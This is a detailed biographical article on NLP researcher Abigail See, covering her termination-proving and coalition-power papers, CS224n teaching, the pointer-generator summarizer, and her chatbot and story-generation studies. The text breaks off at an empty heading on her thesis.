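# Abigail See: From a Stanford PhD in Language Processing to Google DeepMind

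## Education, teaching at Stanford and the move to DeepMind

Abigail See is a British computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which aims to make computers handle human language. She earned her doctorate at Stanford University in 2021 under Christopher Manning, and since January 2022 she has been a research scientist in London at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Her best-known early work is a 2017 program that summarizes news articles and can copy words directly from them. She later studied chatbots and machine-written stories, and at DeepMind she joined the teams that developed Sparrow, a dialogue system, and SynthID-Text, a hidden watermark for AI-generated text. Many people in the field first encountered her as a lecturer in Stanford's NLP course.

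Nearly all of this work involves language models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The lecture slides *Language Models and Recurrent Neural Networks* (See, 2019) start with the unfinished sentence "the students opened their". An older kind of model predicts the next word by counting. If "students opened their" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text, followed by "books" 400 times and "exams" 100 times, the model gives "books" a probability of 0.4 and "exams" 0.1. Counting fails as the context gets longer, because most long strings of words never occur in the collection. A neural network instead learns numerical weights from the text and uses them to compute the probabilities. The recurrent neural network, the main subject of the lecture, reads one word at a time, applies the same weights at every step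 and carries an internal state forward, so in principle it can take in text of any length.

Decoding turns a language model's probabilities into text, for example by always taking the most likely token or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the text, feeds it back into the model and repeats. In See's slides, a network that starts from "my" draws "favorite", then "season", and ends up with "my favorite season is spring". Neural text generation is this loop with a neural network supplying the probabilities. According to the RBC Borealis tutorial *Neural natural language generation sequence level training*, searching for likely tokens gives text that is less varied than human speech, while random sampling gives variety but can make the model repeat itself after one improbable token.

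### Cambridge and Microsoft Research

See studied pure mathematics at Cambridge from 2010 to 2014. She wrote her final-year essay on smoothed analysis and its uses in machine learning. Smoothed analysis measures how an algorithm performs when a little random noise is added to its worst possible inputs, and it helps explain why some algorithms that seem far too slow in theory run quickly in practice. On her Stanford page, See traces her interest in computer science to an internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where she worked on termination analysis, which means proving automatically that a program will eventually stop.

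That work led to a 2013 paper by Cook, See and Zuleger, *Ramsey vs. Lexicographic Termination Proving*. Its first example is a loop that runs as long as two whole numbers, x and y, are both above zero. Each pass either lowers x by one, or lowers y by one and resets x to any value. The loop must stop, but x may jump upwards many times before it does. An earlier tool, Terminator, relied on Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics. It had to verify that over every sequence of passes, of any length, at least one of the two numbers had gone down. Cook, See and Zuleger instead ranked y above x, much as a dictionary ranks the first letter of a word above the second. Each pass must then lower y, or lower x without raising y, so the proof only needs to cover one pass at a time.

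The drawback is that a working ranking is harder to find, and the procedure sometimes has to go back and try another order. The new method still did better in tests on 390 benchmark problems, drawn from device drivers, the Apache web server and other software. With a limit of 300 seconds per problem, it ran out of time on 42 problems, compared with 68 for the older method. The basic method still fails on some simple loops, such as one that moves x towards zero from either side, because lowering x raises its negative. The paper's solution for that case is an extra variable that records which side the loop started from. Urban (2014) later wrote another of the paper's difficult loops as a test program in C.

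In the second Microsoft paper, *The Cost of Principles*, See, Bachrach and Kohli (2014) studied how much bargaining power a political party loses by refusing to work with others. Suppose parties A, B and C hold 100 seats each and a government needs 150. The usual measures give each party a third of the power. But if A and B will never govern together, while C will work with either, the only winning coalitions are A with C and B with C. The Banzhaf index, one standard measure, counts the winning coalitions that a party could bring down by leaving. C could bring down both, and A and B one each, so C holds half the power and the others a quarter each.

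For larger games, See and her co-authors drew a graph with a line between every two compatible players and allowed only coalitions in which everyone is compatible with everyone else. Computing power exactly on an arbitrary graph is intractable unless P = NP, even when all the players have small weights. It is manageable if the players sit on a few left-to-right scales and each tolerates a certain range of positions. In 10,000 simulated games with ten players, players with many possible partners lost power sharply with each partner they gave up, which explains the paper's title. See is listed first, out of alphabetical order, which in computer science usually marks the main contributor. The 2013 paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order there doesn't show who did what.

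### The doctorate

She began her PhD at Stanford in 2015, after these two papers, but had not yet settled on a subject. In *Working AI*, a 2019 interview with the online education company DeepLearning.AI, she said that she "barely knew how to code" at the start, and that she chose NLP because communication is a vital skill that even humans find difficult. In Snorkel AI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Facts and Myths* (2021), she described the path as partly an accident, saying that deep learning was taking off and that she liked both language and the people in Stanford's NLP group.

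Her first Stanford paper, in 2016, was on shrinking translation networks by removing some of their connections, and she shared lead authorship with Minh-Thang Luong. During the doctorate she also interned at Google Brain in Mountain View and at Facebook AI Research in New York, where she worked on controlling what a chatbot says. She received a fellowship from NVIDIA in 2017, Stanford's Lieberman Fellowship in 2018 and a Google PhD Fellowship in 2019. In its 2017 profile of her, NVIDIA noted her interest in making deep learning easier to interpret through representations of text that people could understand better.

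### Teaching CS224n

CS224n is Stanford's course on NLP with deep learning. It took its modern form in 2017, when the university merged an older NLP course with a newer one on neural methods. See describes her role as "co-instructor and Head TA" (head teaching assistant) in 2018 and 2019.

Braden Hancock, who interviewed See for Snorkel AI, said that she had taught the class with Manning and Richard Socher, while See in 2019 named only Manning. A copy of the 2019 course page, *Natural Language Processing with Deep Learning*, supports her account for that year. It lists Manning and See as the two instructors, with See also labelled "Head TA", and Socher as a guest lecturer on 5 March. For 2018, the evidence for her title is her own page, though the slides for 1 February, *Recurrent Neural Networks and Language Models* (See, 2018), confirm that she lectured. Those slides also carry Manning's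 and Socher's names, which would fit Hancock's account, but her 2019 slides carry the same two names, so this is weak evidence that Socher taught the 2018 course.

In 2019 her lectures covered recurrent networks, language models and machine translation from 24 to 31 January, and natural language generation on 26 February. She also led a redesign of the assignments, including the starter code for a final project on SQuAD, a Stanford dataset of questions about short passages of text. In 2018, according to Stanford's *Schedule and Syllabus*, students had three assignments, a midterm exam and a final project. Stanford's page for 2019 lists five weekly assignments and no exam. The course also switched from TensorFlow to PyTorch, another software library for neural networks, and kept PyTorch the following year.

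See told *Working AI* that the field was changing even as they taught it, so much of the syllabus needed replacing every year. In 2018, for example, the readings for a lecture near the end of the course covered pretraining, the practice of training a model on a large body of general text before adapting it to a particular task. By 2019 pretraining had its own lecture, with reading on BERT, a pretrained model Google had released only a few months before. See said "all-new assignments and lectures" had replaced material from 2017, but some material stayed the same across her two years in charge. Stanford told the 2019 students that the previous year's slides were mostly similar, and her language model lectures from the two years use the same examples in nearly the same order.

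The class had 450 Stanford students in 2019, and See oversaw 20 teaching assistants, whose work ranged from writing assignments to subtitling the videos. She compared the job to plate-spinning and said the lectures were only a small, visible part of it. Stanford gave her its Centennial TA Award in 2018 and the Forsythe Teaching Award in 2019.

Her teaching also reached people outside the university. Stanford (2018) could not get permission to publish the 2018 lecture videos, but the 2019 course page links to a recording of each lecture. Other teachers borrowed her slides. Iyyer (2020), in *Text generation*, adapted some for a course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Klein, in *Language Models*, credits her for part of a lecture at Berkeley.

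See told Snorkel AI that when she taught, students with some background in machine learning tended to think that success came from bigger and better network designs. She said they paid too little attention to the choice of data and to whether a system's training conditions matched those in which people would use it.

### The LeCun–Manning debate and other public work

The day after her February 2018 lecture, See moderated a discussion between her advisor and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook and New York University, as part of AI Salon, a series on large questions in the field that she organized for the Stanford AI Lab. They discussed how much structure researchers should build into neural networks rather than letting the networks learn it. LeCun's most famous contribution, the convolutional network, has a built-in assumption that an object in a picture is the same object wherever it appears.

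See (2018) reported in *Deep learning, structure and innate priors* that Manning and LeCun both thought structure necessary, but Manning called it a "necessary good" and LeCun a "necessary evil". Manning argued that a network with the right structure learns more from less data, and at a higher level of abstraction. Since phrases in language nest inside other phrases, he thought that networks for language should have a nested design too, though he admitted that such networks had had mixed success. He said that researchers with huge amounts of data and computing power could get by with "glorified nearest neighbor learning", so they had little reason to build anything better. LeCun objected that every built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data and may soon be obsolete. He guessed that even his own convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

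Manning and LeCun differed most sharply over learning without labelled examples, which both considered essential to progress. Manning thought the right structure would make such learning possible, whereas LeCun thought a machine that could learn that way would find the structure by itself, as the brain learns to detect edges without a convolutional design. See thought this was mostly a chicken-and-egg distinction. That seems to understate the difference a little, since Manning's view favours designing better structure now, while LeCun's favours working on the learning method and expecting the designs to go out of date. LeCun ended by calling language "not that complicated", and one NLP researcher wrote a response to the remark, foldl.me's *LeCun*.

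See did not declare a winner, but her views were closer to Manning's. She had already named the return of linguistic structure as one of the main trends of 2017. In the *Working AI* interview, she said she was excited by research on discrete structure in neural networks. These networks mostly represent things as continuous quantities, and she thought distinct units would help them reason. She was just as pleased with general pretraining, which has since been much more influential than discrete structure. In 2021 she told Snorkel AI that larger models and more training data had fixed some of the problems she had worked on, including bland replies.

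She also organized AI Women, a group meant to make the lab more inclusive, and wrote teaching materials for high-school pupils. One was a two-week project in which pupils build a classifier for tweets, and others introduced graph search and the nearest-neighbour method. She used these materials at AI4ALL and Girls Teaching Girls To Code, two outreach programmes.

She expressed the same conviction in the 2019 interview, where she said that anyone can learn AI and that it is "unnecessarily narrow" to demand a particular degree, university or amount of coding experience. She offered herself as an example. Her example supports the point about coding better than the rest, because she arrived with a Cambridge mathematics degree and two published computer science papers. She said the mathematics let her face equations and proofs without fear.

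See graduated in September 2021 with a thesis on generating stories and conversation. By November she had accepted a job at DeepMind, and she started there in January 2022.

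## The 2017 summarization model that could copy from its source

See began work on her news summarizer as an intern at Google Brain and continued it at Stanford. See, Liu and Manning described the result in *Get To The Point* (2017).

Summarization programs are either extractive or abstractive. An extractive program builds a summary from sentences in the source, while an abstractive one writes new sentences. In *Taming Recurrent Neural Networks for Better Summarization*, a blog post about the paper, See (2017) compared extraction to a highlighter and abstraction to a pen. Most earlier programs were extractive, because a sentence copied whole from the source is sure to be grammatical and at least related to the subject. But nobody could write a plot synopsis of *Great Expectations* by copying its sentences, because Pip narrates the novel in the first person and a synopsis has to fit whole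 chapters into a sentence.

Neural networks had recently made the abstractive approach workable. The best abstractive results on long news articles came from Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*. They used an encoder-decoder network, a design already common in machine translation. See knew the design from her first Stanford paper, *Compression of Neural Machine Translation Models via Pruning* (See, Luong and Manning, 2016). She and her coauthors removed the 40% of a translation network's weights that were closest to zero with little loss of quality. With retraining, they could remove 80% with no loss.

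The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the article and represents each word in its context as a list of numbers. The decoder is another recurrent network, which writes the summary one word at a time. Before each new word, the model gives every word in the article a weight, called its attention, and the weights add up to one. The model uses these weights to average the encoder's lists, then uses the average and the decoder's state to compute a probability for every word in a fixed vocabulary. In See's example, the article begins "Germany emerge victorious in 2-0 win against Argentina". After the decoder has written "Germany", most of the attention falls on "victorious" and "win", and the most likely next word is "beat", which isn't in the article.

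Networks of this kind often got details wrong, such as giving an incorrect match score of 3-2, and repeated themselves, as in "Germany beat Germany beat Germany beat". One real article in the paper reports that Muhammadu Buhari, who had just won Nigeria's presidency, was confident of thwarting criminals and others who contributed to the country's instability. See and her co-authors trained a standard encoder-decoder network as a baseline. It replaced Buhari's name with a placeholder for unknown words and wrote that his administration was confident it would be able to "destabilize nigeria's economy".

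In her blog post, See conjectured about why the network gets names wrong and repeats itself. The network turns each word into numbers, and similar words get similar numbers. A name has to pass through several layers of computation before the network can output it, and the network may output a similar name instead, such as Emily for Anna or Mumbai for Delhi. She suspected that repetition happens because the decoder depends too heavily on the last word it wrote, so a single mistake can start an endless loop.

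### The pointer-generator network

The paper's answer to wrong details was to make copying easy. The network already computes attention over the article's words, so See and her co-authors used those same weights as the probabilities of copying each word. At every step the network also computes a number between 0 and 1, p_gen, which is the share of the probability that goes to generating a word from the vocabulary. The rest goes to copying. The probability that the next word is w is then:

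P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · (sum of the attention on every place where w occurs in the article)

Suppose p_gen is 0.8 and a name missing from the vocabulary receives attention of 0.5. The vocabulary contributes nothing, so the name's probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Without copying, it would be zero, however often the article mentioned the person. A word that is also in the vocabulary gets both contributions, so with the same attention and a vocabulary probability of 0.1, its total is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.10 = 0.18.

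Earlier models could also copy, and the paper names two similar ones from 2016, CopyNet and a model for compressing sentences. Nallapati and his co-authors had a copying component too, but they trained it to switch on only for names and for words outside the vocabulary. See's network learns when to copy. This matters because the baseline also garbled rare words that were in its vocabulary, such as "thwart" in the Buhari article. The change added only 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million, and training took a little over three days, compared with four and a half for the baseline.

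### Coverage

The pointer-generator could copy from its source, but it still repeated itself. Its summary of an article about the Porto football team's return home after a heavy defeat included the same sentence about a puzzled striker three times.

To prevent this, the network keeps a running sum, c, of the attention each word in the article has received, and uses c as an extra input when it computes the next attention weights, a. Training also adds a penalty for attending to the same words again, equal to the sum of min(a_i, c_i) over all the words in the article. For example, suppose an article has three words, with past attention of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Repeating those weights gives a penalty of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0, the highest possible. Shifting to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) reduces the penalty to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

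See and her co-authors adapted coverage from machine translation, where the usual penalty also applies to words that get too little attention, since a translation should deal with every source word about once. A summary leaves out most of the article, so they penalized only repeated attention to the same words. When they gave the network the running sum of its past attention without the penalty, it repeated itself as much as before. They added coverage in a final training phase of about two hours, and repetition fell to roughly the level of human-written summaries.

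### Results on CNN/Daily Mail

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with short summaries published alongside them. The articles average 39 sentences and the summaries three or four. See and her co-authors trained on 287,226 pairs and tested on another 11,490, using only the first 400 tokens of each article.

They scored the output mainly with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "Germany defeated Argentina 2-0" and the program writes "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", three of the four words match but only one of the three pairs does, so ROUGE-1 is 75 and ROUGE-2 is 33. When the texts differ in length, the paper's version of the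 score balances the share of the reference that the summary reproduces with the share of the summary that comes from the reference. Cao (2021) describes both fractions in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency*.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nallapati and colleagues | 35.46 | 13.30 | 32.65 |
| Baseline without copying | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
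| Pointer-generator | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

The best version scores about four points higher than the earlier abstractive system, but the paper claims a gain of only "at least 2". The earlier system used anonymized articles, in which codes replaced names, and scores seem to run lower on that version of the data. A summary made of an article's first three sentences, for example, scores one to two points lower on it. Subtracting that difference leaves an estimated gain of about two points on ROUGE-2 and more on the other two measures, so the claim looks fair.

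The last row of the table shows that taking an article's first three sentences beat the model on every measure. See and colleagues attributed this to journalists putting the most important facts first and to ROUGE penalizing rewording. One reference summary in the dataset reads "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". They noted that "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would be a good alternative but would score zero. But the opening sentences also beat the model on METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases, and by a wider margin, 22.2 to 18.7. ROUGE's strictness therefore can't be the whole explanation, and See and colleagues left the question open.

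Opening sentences can still make a poor summary. In the slides for their conference talk in August 2017, See and colleagues showed an article that starts with a crowd outside a Tokyo department store and the shop's origins in the kimono trade. It takes several more sentences to report the news that the store's new greeter is a robot. The slides also included two newer systems by Paulus and colleagues. Human judges had given the lower rating to the one with the higher ROUGE score. See's paper didn't use human judges, so its evidence that the summaries were accurate comes from examples and from scores that don't measure accuracy directly.

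### How much the model copied

The final version of the model copied whole sentences from the article 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human-written summaries. The average value of p_gen fell from 0.53 at the end of training to 0.17 in the test, so most of the probability went to copying. See and her co-authors thought the likely reason was that the network is given the correct previous word of the reference summary at every step in training, but has only its own output to go on in the test.

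The other 65% of sentences were mostly edited copies. The model cut sentences short, dropped asides and joined fragments from different places. p_gen was highest at those joins and at the full stops that ended a sentence early. The model reworded most freely in sports reports, where it wrote "manchester united beat aston villa 3-1" from an article that has only "3-1 win over". Many of the sports summaries in the training data follow that template.

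Weber, Shekhar and colleagues tested the model the following year, confirmed that it mostly copied, and proposed a way to adjust the amount of copying without retraining. The most detailed criticism came from Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*. They found that the model reproduced about 30% of its sentences unchanged and that only 0.13% of its words were new. They then showed each of 100 summaries, with its original article, to three readers. A majority found factual errors in eight summaries, and the readers reported incomplete sentences in 22.

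Chawla and his co-authors traced many of the errors to the model's attention jumping between parts of an article that share a word. One article said that "Space Invaders" was developed in Japan in the 1970s, then mentioned an earnest discussion of UFOs in "japan's corridors of power". The model copied the start of the first statement and switched to the second at the word "japan", producing the claim that the game was developed in Japan's corridors of power. Copying helps preserve names and numbers, but a sentence can still be false when, as here, every word comes from the article.

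See had conceded much of this in 2017. The paper called the copying of whole sentences "a main area for improvement", and she wrote in her blog post that the model sometimes joined fragments wrongly and could report that Argentina had beaten Germany. Chawla and his co-authors counted the errors and described how they arise. Their count may not hold for the best version of the model, because the copy they tested scored 35.8 on ROUGE-1, close to See's result without coverage and well short of her 39.5 with it.

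They also tried to fix both problems. Giving the network grammatical information about each word raised the share of sentences that weren't straight copies from 69% to 83%, but ROUGE-1 fell by more than a point, which fits See's complaint that the score rewards copying. A separate change discouraged the model's attention from jumping between passages about different people or things. Among the summaries where the original model had made mistakes, readers preferred the changed model's facts in all but one.

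### Replacement by pretrained models

The pointer-generator is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers built on it for a while, and one system from 2018 kept See's design but first selected which parts of the article the network could copy. By the time of Cao's survey in 2021, the leading systems used the Transformer, a network design that relies on attention instead of recurrence. Researchers pretrained these systems and then adapted them to summarization. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues note in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) that today's large language models don't need that adaptation. One of the original reasons for copying has also gone, because newer models read and write pieces of words and can spell out names that were not in their training data.

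Pretraining did not get rid of hallucination, the field's term for plausible statements that the source or the facts don't support, and See was still discussing the problem in 2021. Today's browser summarizers do fairly well. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of American political news from Chrome, Edge and Comet, and used a language model to check each sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and could neither confirm nor rule out something in the remaining 14.7%. Most of the faults were loose wording or added background, which was usually correct, and Xia and colleagues estimated that fewer than one sentence in a hundred was made up. The articles supported 88.3% of sentences in Edge's summaries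 and 76.6% in Chrome's.

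## Studies of chatbots and machine-written stories, 2019–2021

See's next four papers were about chatbots and stories. Researchers call conversation and story writing open-ended tasks because a program has much more freedom in them than in translation. There are countless good replies to "How was your weekend?" but only a limited number of good translations of it. See's doctoral thesis, *Neural Generation of Open-Ended Text and Dialogue* (2021), ranks four tasks from least to most open-ended: translation, summarization, casual conversation and story writing.

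Decoding gets harder as tasks become more open-ended. Translation programs usually rely on beam search, which builds several likely sentences side by side and keeps the most probable. Even in translation this can fail, because the most probable output is often an empty sentence. In stories and conversation, beam search tends to make text dull and repetitive, while random sampling can make it nonsensical.

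Quality is also harder to measure. Researchers usually score translations and summaries by their overlap with a human version. See, Roller and colleagues noted in *What makes a good conversation?* (2019) that for conversation, such scores have little or no correlation with human judgement. See told Snorkel AI that asking people instead is slow and expensive.

### Controlling a chatbot's habits

See did most of the work for the 2019 conversation paper at Facebook AI Research. She asked which chatbot behaviors affect how people rate a whole conversation. She and her co-authors used PersonaChat, a task in which two strangers each receive a few invented traits, such as being left-handed, and get to know each other. Their chatbot was an encoder-decoder network with attention, like the summarizer. They trained it on 2.5 million Twitter messages with replies, then on PersonaChat conversations.

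They tried to control four attributes: repetition, specificity (the use of rarer words), relatedness to the partner's last message, and question-asking. They chose one setting for an entire conversation, such as questions in 70% of replies, and left the network to place the questions where they fit.

One control method was conditional training. A program labels every reply in the training data, for example by checking for a question mark, and sorts the replies into groups. For questions there were 11 groups, numbered 0 to 10, and 70% of the replies in group 7, for instance, contained a question. During training, the decoder receives the group's code along with its usual input at every word, so it learns how the groups differ. Researchers can then change the code to get more or fewer questions. The lowest setting produced questions in 1.4% of replies and the highest in 97.7%.

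The other method, weighted decoding, leaves the trained network alone and changes how the program picks words. Each candidate word w gets the score

score(w) = log P(w) + weight × feature(w)

which the program adds to the score of the sentence so far. P(w) is the network's probability, and the feature measures whatever the researchers want more or less of. Suppose "fun" has a probability of 0.2 and a rarity of 0.2, while "rewarding" has a probability of 0.05 and a rarity of 0.5. With a weight of zero, "fun" wins. With a weight of 5, "fun" scores −1.61 + 1.0 = −0.61 and "rewarding" scores −3.00 + 2.5 = −0.50, so the rarer word wins. A negative weight has the opposite effect, which is how the researchers discouraged repeated phrases.

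Weighted decoding produced nonsense when the weight was too high. When the partner mentioned studying law, the uncontrolled chatbot replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At a weight of 7 for rarity it wrote "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it wrote gibberish. Conditional training gave a narrower range of rarity, but its replies mostly made sense. Unlike weighted decoding, it failed to control relatedness or repetition. Relatedness depends on the partner's message as well as the reply, and the training data contained too few repetitive examples to learn from.

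More than 100 people recruited online chatted with each of 28 versions of the chatbot. After six turns they rated the conversation on eight points, including whether the chatbot made sense, whether it listened, how engaging it was and how human it seemed. Reducing repetition raised the scores on all eight points and brought them close to human scores on everything except humanness.

Once repetition was under control, asking questions made the chatbot even more engaging. People found it most engaging when 65.7% of its replies contained questions, compared with 28.8% in the human conversations, but they rated a chatbot with a rate of 48.9% the best listener. Using rarer words also made the chatbot more engaging, though its replies were somewhat less fluent and made less sense. Adjusting how closely replies related to what the partner had said didn't help at any setting. After reading 100 examples,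 the researchers thought one setting made the chatbot less likely to ignore its partner, but the raters scored it as a slightly worse listener. See and her colleagues suspected that the raters were less tolerant than they were of slightly odd replies, and more tolerant of bland, unrelated ones.

The best version had an average engagement score of 3.1 out of 4, the same as the winner of a recent chatbot competition, which was trained on about 12 times as much data. The match is approximate because the two evaluations differed in details such as conversation length. The best question rate may also be specific to PersonaChat, which tells people to find out about each other. According to the paper, constant questions might be less welcome in ordinary life. More generally, no version came close to people on humanness, even when it did on engagement, so a single rating of "quality" would have hidden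 an important difference.

### GPT-2 as a storyteller

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model pretrained on 40 gigabytes of varied internet text. Some of its samples were impressive, but nobody had studied its writing in detail. In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, See, Pappu and colleagues (2019) compared GPT-2's smallest version with the Fusion Model, a network designed in 2018 for generating stories. Both were trained on stories that Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts. GPT-2 was trained on about 45 times as much text in total but had fewer than half as many parameters.

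GPT-2 was much better than the Fusion Model at connecting a story to its prompt, even though the Fusion Model was designed to do this. The researchers took 1,000 human stories and computed the probability each model gave them after the true prompt and after nine random ones. GPT-2 gave the highest probability to the true pairing 80.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the Fusion Model and 10% for guessing. GPT-2 was also better at recognizing the right order of events. When the researchers swapped neighbouring sentences in human stories, GPT-2 rated at least one scrambled version above the original in 2.2% of cases, compared with 3.4% for the Fusion Model.

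To study decoding, they used both models to generate 150-word stories with top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step and draws one at random according to their probabilities. This method always picks the most likely token when k = 1 and can draw any token when k is as large as the vocabulary.

At low k, both models repeated themselves. With k = 2, GPT-2 wrote "I've always been a strong man" twice in a row, and the models grew more confident as they repeated themselves. In human stories, 60% of the words were different from one another, compared with 42.4% in the Fusion Model's stories at k = 10. GPT-2 was very slightly less repetitive. As k approached the size of the vocabulary, both models reached human levels of variety. See and her co-authors concluded that decoding was the main cause of repetition, and that more pretraining data alone was unlikely to fix it.

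Free sampling could produce stories that lost the point of the prompt, a problem the measurements mostly missed. One prompt said that whenever people say "long live the queen", it extends the queen's life. At k = 10, GPT-2 wrote about a queen of England who was "not being allowed to die". At k = 1000, it used a richer vocabulary but wrote about the Queen inspecting an abandoned plane. See and colleagues thought that progress toward text that was both varied and coherent would come from giving models better reasoning, knowledge and planning.

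The paper had no human evaluation, so its results are better evidence of the stories' variety than of whether anyone would enjoy them. It also can't fully separate the effects of pretraining from those of model design, because GPT-2 is a Transformer and the Fusion Model isn't. See and her co-authors suspected that the Transformer's attention explained GPT-2's stronger link to the prompt. The finding about repetition is more secure because it holds for both models and comes from changing k within each one.

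### Chirpy Cardinal and the Alexa Prize

See then moved from testing chatbots with paid raters to testing one with the public. She and Ashwin Paranjape led Stanford's team in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots for the company's voice assistant. From December 2019, anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could say "let's chat" and reach one of ten teams' chatbots at random. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) describes Stanford's entry, Chirpy Cardinal. Paranjape and See are joint first authors.

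The chatbot was made up of modules that all ran at once each time the user spoke. Any module could offer a reply with a priority attached, and the system used the one with the highest priority. If that reply left the user with nothing to respond to, a second module added a question or a new topic. In the paper's sample conversation, the user plans to meet friends and GPT-2 writes the reply. When the user mentions watching a movie, the word triggers a film module, which follows a mostly handwritten script.

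The chatbot used GPT-2 mainly in a module for talking about everyday life and feelings. For this role, GPT-2 had further training on conversations in which one person responds sympathetically to another's story. The module opened with a question written by a person. For each later turn, GPT-2 produced 20 possible replies, and the program normally chose one that contained a question. If fewer than a third of the replies contained questions, the module ended its part of the conversation. These exchanges averaged only 2.75 chatbot turns, because longer ones tended to become incoherent. A second version of GPT-2 turned Wikipedia passages into conversational remarks, which were sometimes false.

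The team also ran experiments on live users. One tested three ways for the chatbot to respond to a person's likes and dislikes. About 59% of users wanted to go on sharing opinions when the chatbot always agreed, and about the same share did when it asked for their reasons and then politely disagreed. The share was 53% when it disagreed at first and then let the user win it over. The team took this as a sign that people can enjoy disagreement if the chatbot handles it well.

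At the end of the public phase, Chirpy Cardinal had an average user rating of 3.6 out of 5, within 0.1 of the highest-rated systems. Half of its conversations lasted less than two minutes and 16 seconds, but a tenth lasted more than 12 minutes. Modules with more scripted content were generally more strongly associated with high ratings than the freer ones. Replies that GPT-2 supplied when no other module had an answer were associated with low ratings, though this may only be because those conversations were already going badly.

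Stanford reached the finals as one of two wildcard teams, according to Amazon Science's *Five Alexa Prize finalists announced*. At the finals, held behind closed doors in July 2020, it came second with a score of 3.17, according to Emory NLP's *Alexa Prize Winner 2020* (2020). Emory won with 3.81, and the Czech Technical University scored 3.14. These scores aren't comparable with the 3.6, which came from ordinary users. Stanford received $100,000 for second place, according to *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge*, but no team met Amazon's goal of a 4.0 rating and coherent, engaging conversations lasting 20 minutes.

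In *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, Gabriel, Liu and colleagues at Amazon found neural generation promising but thought it needed more research before teams could fully rely on it in live conversation.

### Why users were dissatisfied

See used the conversations for her last Stanford paper, *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot* (See and Manning, 2021), which was nominated for best paper at its conference. She and Manning studied only the everyday-life module, where GPT-2 wrote the replies. They collected 393,841 of these replies, each with the preceding conversation and the user's response, and examined a random 100 for errors.

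In 22 of the 100 cases, the user's words were unclear, often because of background noise or faulty speech recognition, and in 12, the user had already complained. The second column of the table leaves out these cases.

| Error in the chatbot's reply | All 100 replies | 69 replies without these problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the user's message | 20% | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 17% | 10.1% |
| Unfounded or strange assumption | 15% | 17.4% |
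| Asked for something already answered | 12% | 15.9% |
| Unclear | 12% | 7.2% |
| Repeated itself | 6% | 4.3% |
| Insulting | 1% | 1.4% |
| At least one error | 53% | 46.4% |

Hallucination here mostly means responding to things the user never said. The strange assumptions were failures of common sense. In the paper's opening example, a user says their cat threw up on the couch, and the chatbot asks, "oh no! did you get a new cat?" Noise clearly made errors more common, but nearly half the replies had errors even without it.

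Only eight of the chatbot's 53 errors led users to show dissatisfaction immediately, and some users helped the chatbot by explaining things such as what cleaning a room involves. See and Manning counted eight types of response as signs of dissatisfaction: asking what the chatbot meant, saying it had misheard, pointing out repetition, criticizing it, objecting on privacy grounds, being offensive, asking to change the subject and asking to stop. Asking to stop is only a rough measure of dissatisfaction, because every user has to end the conversation eventually.

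Repetition was the error users tolerated least, and it predicted six of the eight signs of dissatisfaction. If the chatbot failed to address a user's unhappiness, the user was more likely to use offensive language, even after a good reply. Privacy complaints had little to do with the chatbot's errors. Some users talked openly about their feelings, while others were suspicious when asked "What are you up to today?"

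See and Manning then tried to predict user dissatisfaction. They labelled 3,240 user responses by hand, then labelled the rest automatically by comparing each one with the most similar hand-labelled responses. They trained a language model on the labelled responses. Given a conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the chance that the user's next message would show dissatisfaction.

The predictions correlated only weakly with the automatic labels (0.30, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship). The model relied more on signs that the user was already annoyed than on the quality of the reply, and its predictions had almost no correlation with the chatbot's errors.

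The model was more useful for choosing between replies to the same message. In 270 conversations where a good answer was possible, See and Manning compared the reply with the lowest predicted dissatisfaction to a random alternative. An evaluator who didn't know which was which preferred the model's choice in 46.3% of cases and the random reply in 35.6%. This evidence is modest because there was only one evaluator and, although See and Manning reported a p-value of 0.03, a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.06. The comparison was also with a random reply, while the live chatbot normally chose the longest reply that contained a question.

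Recognizing dissatisfaction after the fact looked easier, at least when users voiced it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) studies a harder case, in which users report whether a reply disappointed them, and finds that their next messages reveal this only "to some extent". See and Manning counted only the dissatisfaction that users voiced, so they probably missed some.

### The thesis and her views in 2021

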